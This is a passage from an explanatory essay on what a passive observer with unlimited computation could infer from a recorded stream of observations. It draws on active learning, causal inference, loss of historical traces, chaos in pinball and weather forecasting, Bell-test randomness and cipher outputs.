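Blaine replies that it would not matter to the civilisation that Ashley's brain had chosen the queries. In the *Hamlet* example, Ashley decided to read the play, but an eavesdropper who saw the same pages could predict the 14 as well as she could. Blaine adds that her eyes do not point at random. In Arbital's text, he says the eyeball is making "intelligent queries", controlled by Ashley rather than the eavesdropper.

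Blaine makes two separate claims, that enough thought can make up for being unable to choose the data and that Ashley chose her data well.

### Ten trials or a thousand

Suppose a chemist wants to know an alloy's melting point to within one degree, and any value between 0 and 1,000 °C is equally likely. She heats a sample to 500 °C and it stays solid, so she tries 750 °C. That sample melts, so she tries 625 °C, and so on. Each trial halves the remaining range, and after 10 trials the range is 1,000/1,024 of a degree wide. If the alloy melts at 637 °C, her final range is 636.7 to 637.7 °C.

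A colleague who receives samples heated to random temperatures learns much more slowly. After n samples, neighbouring temperatures are about 1,000/n degrees apart on average, so the colleague needs on the order of 1,000 samples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the same figures for a cut-off between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.001. In general, the number of random examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, while the number of chosen queries grows only with log(1/ε) (*Interactive Machine Learning*, 2025). For an accuracy of one part in a million, the chemist would need 20 trials and her colleague about a million.

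The difference comes from how much information each result carries. The chemist always picks a temperature at which both results are equally likely, so she gains one bit per trial. A random temperature usually falls outside the remaining range, where the result is already certain. Once the range is down to two degrees, only one random trial in 500 falls inside it, and a random trial yields about 0.0014 bits on average.

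Someone who already knows the melting point can teach it with even fewer examples than the chemist needs. Zhu and colleagues note that two are enough, one just below the melting point and one just above it, whatever the required accuracy.

### Reading the chemist's notes

An assistant who reads the notes of all 10 trials learns the melting point exactly as well as the chemist did. Let v be the melting point, qₖ the temperature of trial k and rₖ its result. The probability of the whole record is then

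P(record | v) = Πₖ P(qₖ | earlier trials) × P(rₖ | qₖ, v).

If the chemist knows nothing about v beyond what is in her notes, her choices of temperature depend only on the earlier trials. The factors for those choices are then the same for every v, so they cancel when the assistant calculates the posterior. If the chemist and the assistant began with the same prior, they end with the same posterior.

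The assistant could learn almost as much from the temperatures alone. *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) studies an eavesdropper who sees a learner's questions but not the answers. When the learner keeps halving the range, each new question reveals the previous answer. For example, a second trial at 750 °C shows that the first sample stayed solid. The assistant can work out nine results from the 10 temperatures, which leaves a range of about two degrees.

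Hiding the answer takes extra questions. If the chemist wants the eavesdropper to have at most one chance in ten of guessing the melting point to within 50 degrees, the formulas proved by Tsitsiklis and colleagues show that at least 23 trials are needed and 27 are enough. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2019) extends the analysis to noisy answers and to several dimensions. Ashley is not trying to hide anything, so where she looks probably reveals a good deal about what she has just learned.

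The assistant does much worse on a question the chemist was not asking. Suppose the samples have a coating that changes colour at a temperature unrelated to the melting point and equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and the notes also give each sample's colour. The 10 temperatures the chemist tried divide the scale into 11 ranges. The widest covers half the scale, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and so on down to two ranges of about one degree on either side of the last trial. Half the time, the colour change falls in the widest range, and the assistant learns only that it happens below 500 °C. On average, the assistant gets about 2 bits from the notes about the colour change, compared with 10 about the melting point. Testing a thousand samples at random temperatures would have located both to within a degree or so.

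Unlimited computing power would not help the assistant, because the notes do not contain the information needed. Ashley's intelligent choices make the record provide many answers to her own questions, but they can leave the eavesdropper with little information about other questions.

### People who watch instead of choosing

Experiments with children show a separate effect that doesn't come from the information in the data. In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) taught 95 children aged five to seven what determines how much water an object displaces. Some children predicted each result themselves. The others saw predictions supposedly made by another child, which the researchers had calculated from each participant's own initial beliefs. Both groups saw equally informative evidence.

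The children who made their own predictions later answered 91 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 81 per cent for those who watched. On new kinds of problem the figures were 75 and 67 per cent. The evidence for a real difference is modest, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had improved. If the effect is real, it must come from how the children processed the evidence, and an ideal reasoner would not show it. People also don't always learn better by choosing. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, toddlers learned the names of objects better when another child had chosen which objects they would hear named.

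### Automata and ciphers

Sometimes random examples contain all the necessary information, but extracting it takes too much computation. The standard example is the finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it from one internal state to another, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string.

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed how to learn an unknown automaton by asking two kinds of question. The learner can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string. It can also propose a complete automaton and, if the proposal is wrong, receive a counterexample, which is a string on which the two machines disagree. To find out whether two strings lead to different states, the learner adds the same ending to both and checks whether the automaton accepts one and rejects the other.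 The time required is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

Kearns and Valiant's 1994 paper *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* showed that learning automata from random examples is probably far harder, because an efficient method would break the RSA cipher even if its predictions were only slightly better than guesses. In their example, Alice publishes a procedure for encrypting messages to her and keeps the decryption key secret. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each gives her a ciphertext with its correct decryption. If she could efficiently learn the decryption rule from such examples, she could read Alice's mail. Kearns and Valiant extend the argument to rules as simple as automata.

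This cipher differs from the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key of the same length. Eve can learn nothing about a message encrypted that way, however long she computes. With Alice's published procedure, the learning problem is "fair" in terms of information, because a short decryption rule exists and fits all the examples.

Unlimited computation removes the difficulty with automata. A machine with 100 states that reads strings of 0s and 1s needs, for each state, a successor for each symbol and a label of accept or reject, so there are at most 100^200 × 2^100, or about 10^430, such machines. The unlimited analyst can list them all and cross out each one that disagrees with an example. A machine that is wrong about more than 1 per cent of strings has a probability of at most 0.99^100,000, or about 10^−436, of agreeing with 100,000 independent random examples. Even with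 10^430 candidates, the probability that at least one machine this inaccurate remains on the list is less than one in a million.

The imagined civilisation can't use this method, because it has only about 10^100 computations. Unless it finds a shortcut, the lack of queries may remain a serious obstacle. It would do much better with a transcript of someone else using Angluin's method, because it could run the method on the recorded answers and get the same automaton with little effort.

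A learner who chooses its own questions can learn more slowly than one who watches someone else's choices. Suppose an automaton accepts only one string of 20 bits, like a lock with 20 switches. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Angluin shows that a learner who tries one string at a time may need 1,048,575 tries (2^20 − 1) to identify it. Someone who sees the owner open the lock once learns the string.

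### Two causal stories for one record

Some questions remain open even for an unlimited analyst with endless observations. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Suppose a record lists, for each round, which box an expert opened and which box held the prize, but not which was settled first. The two always match, and each box comes up half the time. This could be because someone hides the prize and tells the expert where it is, or because the expert picks a box and someone then puts the prize in it.

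| | Prize determines choice | Choice determines prize |
|---|---|---|
| Record shows box 1 opened, prize in box 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Record shows box 2 opened, prize in box 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Record shows a mismatch | 0 | 0 |
| Prize is in box 1 if an outsider makes the expert open box 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The stories give the same probabilities for everything in the record, so even a billion rounds would leave their relative odds unchanged from the prior. They differ only in what would happen if someone intervened. A video showing when the prize went into the box could distinguish them, but the record doesn't contain that information.

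The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers how often the prize is in box 1 when the expert opens box 1. Doing covers what would happen if an outsider made the choice. Imagining covers whether an expert who opened box 1 and won would also have won with box 2.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two boxes are typical. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every causal model, knowing all the observational probabilities leaves some questions about interventions undetermined, and knowing all the interventional probabilities leaves some questions about imagined alternatives undetermined. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception, just as a random number between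 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half.

The theorem leaves some causal questions answerable. Suppose two coins land independently, and a bell tends to ring when both show heads. If the bell were causing both coins to land as they do, the coins would normally be correlated, so their independence is evidence against that explanation. This inference assumes that no hidden influences cancel out exactly. *Causal Inference* (2025) notes that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those required to describe correlations. Bareinboim (2025) treats the question, the data and the assumptions as three separate inputs that together determine whether an answer exists. Solomonoff's prior would give odds for the two stories about the boxes, but those odds would reflect only the lengths of the programs.

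### When the record contains experiments

A reader can settle causal questions from a record alone if the person who made it ran experiments. Suppose that in some rounds the expert ignores any tips and chooses a box by tossing a coin, and that the record shows the toss. The expert will find the prize in about half of these rounds if it is already in place, and in all of them if someone puts it in whichever box the expert chooses. A single frog rules out the second explanation, while ten prizes in a row multiply its odds by 1,024.

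Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data can include experimental results. The data in a scientific paper, for example, are still experimental for someone who only reads it. Readers might not even need to know which events were experiments, since Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which a network inferred causal relations without that information.

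Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to imitate an expert working with five linked variables, A to E. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize one of them. In the training data, D never influenced E. The researchers then tested the network on systems in which E depended mainly on D. It experimented, found the new link and came close to the highest possible score.

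But the network had to intervene in the new system during the test, and observing it was not enough. The network had learned from the recordings how to experiment, which does not help an eavesdropper, who cannot act and can use only the results of experiments that other people happened to perform.

Recorded explanations can also help. In another of their tests, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so it was impossible to tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape. When the three features no longer occurred together, those networks chose objects by shape. Ashley's record contains years of other people's explanations, as well as every experiment she watched or read about.

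### Reasons that the record leaves out

The formula for the chemist's notes assumed that her choices depended only on what the notes contained. When someone chooses using knowledge that isn't in the record, their choices are evidence of that knowledge. The expert in the box game knows where the prize is, so an observer who sees her open box 1 can correctly predict that the prize is there, even without hearing the tip.

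The same record misleads an observer who starts to play. If he picks box 1 himself but treats the choice as though the expert had made it, he will again be certain of a prize. His real chance is one half. In Pearl's notation,

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2,

where "do" marks a choice imposed from outside.

Ortega and colleagues show how this mistake can reinforce itself in a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator who doesn't know which machine is best copies the expert's habits and counts his own choices as evidence of which it is. Suppose he tries machine 3 and wins nothing. He correctly divides the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by three. But he also multiplies them by six,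 because an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best. The odds he gives machine 3 therefore double, even though he lost. In two of the three sample runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the imitator settles on a wrong machine.

Ortega and colleagues point out that more recordings would not solve this problem, even if they contained every possible sequence of choices and results, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. The imitator needs a hypothesis about why the expert acted as she did. The factor of six is still correct for someone who only watches. An observer who sees a real expert choose machine 3 and lose should become more confident in that machine.

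### How far Blaine's reply holds

Blaine's eavesdropper only has to predict what Ashley will see next, and her reasons for acting mostly help with that. They could mislead the eavesdropper if she began to choose differently, for example by guessing at boxes after years of acting on tips. But Blaine's stream contains everything that reached Ashley's senses, so it would include the tips and probably show when they stopped. Ortega and colleagues expect hidden reasons to do little harm when the observations reveal so much about them. A hospital register that lists treatments but not the doctors' reasons for choosing them is much more likely to mislead.

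The stream would still omit some influences on Ashley. She mentions alcohol's direct effect on her neurons, and Blaine leaves out the signals her brain sends to her muscles. She thinks those signals mattered when she was an infant, because her brain could compare them with how the room seemed to move. Blaine concedes that including them would make prediction easier. But his stream includes signals from the nerves that sense the position of her limbs, so the eavesdropper could often infer her movements anyway.

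Ashley's future will mostly resemble her past, which also supports his reply. Guarantees like the one for 100,000 random strings apply to new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones, a condition that Kearns and Valiant include in their definition of learning. Ashley will probably keep looking at the kinds of things she has looked at before, and her record has the most information about those.

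The reply is weaker as a claim about which facts the record reflects. The civilisation's long study can overcome some of the computational disadvantage of passive data, though perhaps not enough to learn a large automaton from random strings. But it cannot answer a question about the coating that the chemist's 10 trials left open, or decide between causal stories that fit everything Ashley saw. For such facts, Blaine has to rely on his other claim, that Ashley chose her data well. That claim's truth depends on whether she, or someone she watched or read, had a reason to investigate those facts.

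## Lost traces, chaos and chance

The chemist could have located the coating's colour change by testing more samples. For some facts, no choice of observations would be enough. The evidence may have vanished before anyone looked, or the outcome may depend on details finer than any instrument can measure, or it may not be determined by anything that exists beforehand. Unlimited computing power doesn't help in these cases. But scientists have discovered facts that people had declared unknowable, so a claim that something is unknowable needs an argument about the data, not just a list of failed methods.

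### How information about the past fades

Suppose a switch starts on or off with equal probability, then flips each minute with probability 0.01. An observer who sees only its present position wants to know its first one. If on counts as +1 and off as −1, each minute multiplies the value by 1 with probability 0.99 and by −1 with probability 0.01, which averages to 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. After n minutes, the correlation between the first position and the present one is therefore 0.98ⁿ, and the two match with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2.

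| Minutes | Correlation with the start | Probability of a match | Mutual information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.013 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 0.50002 | 0.000000001 |

An observer with a minute-by-minute record could read the first entry. The decay matters equally for events before the record begins and after it ends, because the switch's present position gives as little information about its position 500 minutes from now as about its position 500 minutes ago.

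In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel apply a general theorem of this kind to evolution. The theorem covers any system with a finite number of states that meets four conditions: the probabilities of moving between states stay constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, the system can stay in the same state for a step, and its next state depends only on its present one. The mutual information between the system's past and present then shrinks towards zero exponentially fast and, by the data-processing inequality, never increases along the way. The theorem is pure mathematics, so it applies to a gas as well as to a population of animals, but only observation can show whether a particular gas or population meets the conditions.

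Laplace's intelligence could work out the past from the present because it knew the state of everything. Sober and Steel point out that the laws must also be one-to-one, not just deterministic, so that each present has only one possible past. Otherwise, two different pasts could lead to exactly the same present, and even perfect knowledge of that present wouldn't be enough to tell which past occurred. Babbage's library of air also relies on the laws being one-to-one. If they are, the first position of the switch may still be recoverable from the exact state of every atom in the room, but an observer who sees only the switch doesn't have those data.

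Chance does not always erase evidence of the past. Suppose a past state of 0 leads to a present 0 with probability 0.96, and a past state of 1 leads to a present 0 with probability 0.02. Seeing a 0 now multiplies the odds of a past 0 by 48.

Some processes never lose all information about their past. Sober and Steel consider a population of fixed size in which, at each step, one individual copies itself and one dies. Each individual has either trait A or trait B. Without mutation, one trait eventually takes over and the population can never change again, which breaks the theorem's second condition. Suppose all 100 members now have A, and compare the hypothesis that all 100 had A in the distant past with the hypothesis that only 5 did. If the traits make no difference to survival or reproduction, A takes over from 5 individuals with probability 5/100. The observation therefore favours the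 first hypothesis by a factor of 20, however distant that past is.

By Sober and Steel's formula, natural selection lowers this factor to 2.4 if B is 10 per cent less fit than A, because A would often have taken over from a small start, and raises it to about 23,000 if B is 10 per cent fitter. Darwin reasoned similarly about common ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins help any large swimmer, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they inherited fins from a common ancestor. Useless or harmful similarities are much better evidence.

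Branching also preserves information. An ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a recent one with two, because each descendant provides some separate evidence. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which compares events along a single chain of causes.

### Pessimists and optimists about the past

Philosophers disagree about how much of the deep past is recoverable. In *Making Prehistory*, Derek Turner argues that it is harder to know about the past than about things too small to see. Nobody can manipulate a dinosaur's environment and watch what happens, as physicists can with electrons. Theories in physics also tend to suggest new ways to detect small things, whereas theories about fossils often explain why the evidence is gone.

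Carol Cleland is more optimistic in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* (2011). She relies on the asymmetry of overdetermination, the idea that most events leave many traces and a small selection of them is enough to infer the event. When a ball breaks a window, for example, an investigator needs only a few pieces of the glass to work out that a window broke. Preventing the break would have been easy, but removing every trace of it afterwards is very hard. Turner replies that traces may be sufficient to determine an event without being sufficient for anyone to discover it.

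Suppose that many copies of the switch started in the same position and then flipped independently. After 100 minutes, about 80 of them would be needed to supply one bit about that position, and after 500 minutes about 800 million. Each further 100 minutes multiplies the number by 57. Cleland's many traces can therefore make up for decay if there are enough of them or if they fade slowly. The disagreement depends on these two conditions, which vary from case to case. For example, broken glass lasts for centuries, but the sound of the break is gone in a second.

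Adrian Currie thinks the debate neglects how scientists generate, curate and manage data. In *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back* (2020), he argues that this matters as much as the destruction of traces over geological time. A museum can lose the label that makes a fossil useful, but it can also keep a specimen until someone invents a new way to examine it. The available evidence about an event may therefore increase as time passes.

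This happened with the colours of dinosaurs, which Turner had cited as something scientists would probably never learn. According to Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*, scientists assumed for decades that pigments hardly ever survive fossilisation. But some fossil feathers contain melanosomes, tiny packets of the pigment melanin that palaeontologists had mistaken for the remains of bacteria. Their shape indicates the colour. According to Smithsonian Magazine, researchers used them to reconstruct *Anchiornis*, a small feathered dinosaur, as black and white with some red on its head. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015), Turner admitted that he had lost his bet, but denied that one success did much to support optimism about what we can learn about the past in general.

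The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce addressed the question in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He held that the truth is what investigators would eventually agree on, so he had to account for forgotten details of history, lost books and other "buried secrets". He answered that nobody should assume that a clear question would remain unanswered if investigation went on long enough, and he gave the example of the stars, whose composition had seemed unknowable until shortly before he wrote. The switch is a counterexample if its position is the only trace of how it started. Peirce's answer is more convincing as a warning that we rarely know we have found every trace.

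### Comte and the composition of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers might determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but could never study their chemical composition. Chemists at the time analysed a substance by handling a sample, and nobody could fetch one from a star.

In 1859 the German scientists Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element emits and absorbs its own set of wavelengths. Sodium in a flame, for instance, emits yellow light at the same wavelengths as a pair of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. The lines are dark because sodium in the Sun's outer layers absorbs that light. By the 1860s, astronomers were identifying elements in other stars the same way.

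The optician Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped more than 500 dark lines in sunlight two decades before Comte made his claim. Some of the evidence was already on paper, but nobody knew how to interpret it. Comte had good grounds for saying that no known method could reveal a star's composition. To show that the starlight itself lacked the information, he would have needed to argue that it would look the same whatever the star was made of, which is false.

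But his claim would have been nearly right about most star catalogues of his time, which listed positions and brightnesses. Even an unlimited analyst could have learned little chemistry from those. Kirchhoff and Bunsen had more data than the Sun's spectrum, because they could compare it with the spectra of flames in a laboratory. An unlimited analyst might have managed without the flames by working out from possible laws of physics which wavelengths each kind of atom absorbs.

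### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uses a simplified pinball table to show a limit of a different kind. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat table without friction. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. A ball bounces between them, always leaving a disk at the same angle at which it arrived. Now compare two paths that start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart:

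1. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the directions of the surface differ by an angle of at least d/R.
2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by at least 5. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm. Of two paths that began an atom's width apart, one may then hit the next disk in the centre while the other misses it.

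The calculation is simple geometry, so more computing power would not help. The limit is how precisely the analyst knows the starting position, and each bounce uses up about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) of that precision. Someone who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after three or four bounces. Knowing it a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine bounces. To predict a hundred bounces, the analyst would need to know the position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres.

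The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics allows an object as heavy as the ball to be prepared more precisely than Heninger claims. Heninger argues that the principle rules out better than atomic precision, but for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation gives a limit near 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces instead of 12. In practice, the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil the prediction sooner. The exact number hardly affects the argument, because even an enormous gain in precision adds only a few bounces.

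A film of the game would help the analyst work out the starting position but not predict the next bounce. Each bounce on film lets the analyst calculate the starting position about five times more precisely, so after ten bounces the analyst knows it far better than any camera could have measured it at the time. But the next bounce depends on further digits of that position, which cannot yet be calculated from the film.

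### What stays predictable in a chaotic system

Heninger concludes that chaos limits how skilled any intelligence can be. One reply is that the statistics of a chaotic system may remain predictable when the details do not. An analyst who cannot tell which disk the ball will hit after 30 bounces may still be able to calculate how often a ball stays among the disks for that long. That gives well-founded probabilities, which are all that "predictable in principle" requires. In some systems even the statistics are harder to predict, because the system switches unpredictably between long-lasting patterns with different statistics.

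Weather forecasters use the same approach to predict several weeks ahead. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a neural network that forecasts only the slowly changing components of the weather and ignores the fine details. It performed about as well as the leading European physics-based system, and by several measures it did better for the fifth and sixth weeks.

Another reply is that an agent can steer away from chaos. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that brings it back, and avoid the disks. Critics of his essay thought this undermined his conclusion about skill. A player who catches the ball knows where it is again, so the errors from earlier bounces no longer matter, and the player needs to predict only as far as the next catch. A pendulum balanced upside down will normally fall, but vibrating its pivot fast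 enough can keep it upright without anyone predicting its motion.

This is a good objection to a limit on what an agent can achieve. It doesn't extend how far ahead an analyst who only reads a record can predict, because such an analyst cannot steer events. But the record becomes easier to predict when the people in it are steering. Much of what Ashley sees stays orderly because she and others correct small deviations before they grow. For example, she catches a cup before it slips off the table and turns the wheel when her car drifts.

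### Weather beyond two weeks

Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More recent simulations suggest limits of 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 days in the tropics.

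In the simple geometry of pinball, each fivefold gain in precision adds another predictable bounce, so greater precision can always extend the forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit for the atmosphere, where smaller errors grow faster. Suppose that halving the initial error adds one day of useful forecasts, and that each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. Even endless halvings would then add no more than two days in total. Scientists sometimes call this finite limit the real butterfly effect.

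Vonich and Hakim reported forecast skill beyond 30 days. They used GraphCast, a neural network trained on records of past weather, and chose 732 starting times in 2020. For each one they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the comparison to 14 days. On average, the error at ten days fell by 86 per cent. For 61 of the starting times they extended the comparison to 32 days, and the forecasts kept some measurable skill until day 33.

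Vonich and Hakim therefore fitted the starting states to the later weather, much as one might work out a pinball's starting position from a film of the game. An analyst whose stream ends on the first day cannot do this, because the method needs the next month's weather. They present the results as proof that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in real time.

The 14-day fits stayed better than ordinary forecasts until nearly day 30, although they used no weather from after day 14. This was not a genuine 30-day forecast, because the fitting had used the real weather to keep the simulated weather close to it until day 14, with errors about as small as those of an ordinary forecast on its fifth day. A simulation that accurate on day 14 should remain useful for some time afterwards, even if two weeks is the true limit of forecasting. The 32-day fits lost their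 advantage at around day 37, only five days after the fitted period.

The fits may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design, they reduced the error at four days by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself for each date. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting state. When they adjusted the network separately for each day of the forecast, the reduction was 87 per cent.

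A close fit therefore cannot show whether the errors came from the original measurements or from the network. Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting state only if they also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. These changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, so the two networks' results agreed much better, but most of GraphCast's earlier improvement was lost. Vonich and Hakim now doubt whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

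Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that networks of this kind lack the butterfly effect. They attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. The networks learn how those motions affect large weather systems on average, but do not reproduce the errors that grow from them. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather 24 hours per step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in physics-based models, and the useful range fell to 2.0 days. GraphCast's long fits may therefore describe a smoother atmosphere than the real one. Vonich and Hakim had suggested instead that small errors may matter less to large weather systems than Lorenz thought. The fits alone do not show which explanation is right, and two weeks remains a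 reasonable estimate of the limit for forecasts that use only past data.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would need about 10³⁰ years of data. It assumed that forecasters would find a past day that closely resembled today and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks learned to forecast from about 40 years of data, so the people who relied on that estimate, like Comte, had described the limit of a method.

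The same researchers trained networks to reconstruct earlier weather from the present state. These were accurate for 6.5 days into the past, while matching networks were accurate for 9.1 days into the future. Weather amplifies small uncertainties about its future. It also loses traces of its past because friction and the mixing of heat smooth out differences in the atmosphere, so different pasts lead to almost the same present.

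### Numbers that nobody could have known

Extra data, such as a film of the tosser's thumb, might make a coin toss predictable. But certain quantum experiments provide evidence that no earlier information would be enough to predict their results. In June 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a service based on such an experiment, the Colorado University Randomness Beacon, which publishes random numbers for uses such as selecting jurors.

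The experiment is called a Bell test, after the physicist John Bell. A simplified version is a game for two measuring stations that cannot communicate. In each round, each station receives a random setting, 1 or 2, and produces a result, + or −. The stations win if their results match, unless both received setting 2, in which case they win if their results differ.

Suppose the results for both settings are fixed before each round. To win with the first three combinations of settings, the first station's result for setting 1 must equal both of the second station's results, and its result for setting 2 must equal the second station's result for setting 1. All four results are then the same, so the stations lose when both have setting 2. Stations with fixed results can therefore win for at most three of the four combinations, or 75 per cent of rounds on average. But if the stations measure pairs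 of entangled photons, particles of light with linked properties, quantum mechanics allows them to win about 85 per cent of rounds.

If an analyst knew everything that happened before the round and could predict the result for every setting, those predictions would form a fixed list, which wins at most 75 per cent of the time. So if the stations win more often than that, some of the predictions must be wrong. This holds however the analyst reaches the predictions, so it applies even to an unlimited analyst. That makes the argument much stronger than evidence that a sequence looks random, since the digits of pi look random but can be computed.

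The beacon uses a more elaborate statistical test, described in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024). A laser creates entangled photons, which travel through optical fibres to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are travelling, each station randomly chooses one of two settings. It then records its result before even a signal moving at the speed of light could reach it with information about the other station's choice.

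The experiment runs 250,000 trials per second. Each trial supplies about 0.0003 bits of randomness on average, so it takes about 10.8 seconds to accumulate the required 820 bits. A computer program then condenses the uneven raw results into 512 bits that are almost exactly uniform. In its first 40 days, the system succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. It also publishes linked digital fingerprints of each step, so outsiders can detect later tampering.

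### What the certificate assumes

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- No signal travels faster than light.
- The stations choose their settings independently of the measuring devices and of anything known about them beforehand.
- The measurements of time and distance are accurate.
- The equipment that records and processes the results works correctly and securely.

Engineers can check the last two, and physics strongly supports the first. The second is harder to establish. Bierhorst, Knill and colleagues call it "ultimately untestable" in *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (2017), though they note that scientists rely on something like it whenever they choose what to measure. Their experiment used about 264 million random bits to choose settings and produced 256 new ones. Someone who doubts that the input bits were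 independent of the photons therefore has reason to doubt the new bits too.

Suppose some event in the distant past fixed the stations' settings and the photons' behaviour so that they imitated quantum mechanics. The stations could then win more than 75 per cent of rounds even though every result was settled in advance. Solomonoff induction includes programs that calculate such a universe. If one of them were short and correct, an unlimited analyst with enough data could find it and predict the beacon's numbers. Nobody has any evidence for such a program, but a Bell test cannot rule it out.

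Krister Shalm, a physicist on the project, described true randomness in NIST's announcement as "something that nothing in the universe can predict in advance". The experiment doesn't quite prove that its results are random in this sense. The de Broglie–Bohm theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, although it is deterministic. In this theory, the result at one station can depend instantly on the setting at the other, through the exact positions of particles. The theory also implies that nobody can learn those positions well enough to send messages faster than light or to predict results better than ordinary quantum mechanics does.

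Researchers still dispute whether a better theory could improve on those probabilities. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argued in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (2010) that none could, if experimenters can choose their settings freely. Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, objected that the argument misuses the idea of free choice and would make the de Broglie–Bohm theory incompatible with free will. Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, disagrees with part of the earlier criticism but finds a different unjustified assumption in the proof. On his account, quantum mechanics is guaranteed to give the best possible predictions only when it makes an outcome certain or leaves it completely uncertain, so a theory that improved on a probability of 90 per cent would remain possible. To use such a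 theory, an analyst would need data about whatever it adds to quantum mechanics, which a stream of ordinary measurement results might not contain.

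## What a civilisation bound by physics could compute

A stream may contain everything needed to predict it and still be too hard for any civilisation to predict. The clearest examples are the outputs of ciphers, which people design to be this hard to predict.

### A cipher with a 256-bit key

Suppose someone chooses a secret key by tossing a fair coin 256 times. She uses the key to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and sends the results in order as a stream of bits. The programming library Jax generates random numbers in much this way, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

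An analyst who knows the cipher's design but not the key has 2^256 keys to consider, or about 10^77. If the cipher is good, each new bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so about 2^(256−n) of them fit after n bits. After 256 bits about one wrong key is left, and after 276 the chance that any is left is about one in a million. The unlimited analyst tries every key, keeps the one that fits and predicts the rest of the stream. If the analyst must also work out the cipher's design, and describing that design takes 5,000 bits, the analyst's total surprise over the whole stream is at most about 5,256 bits.

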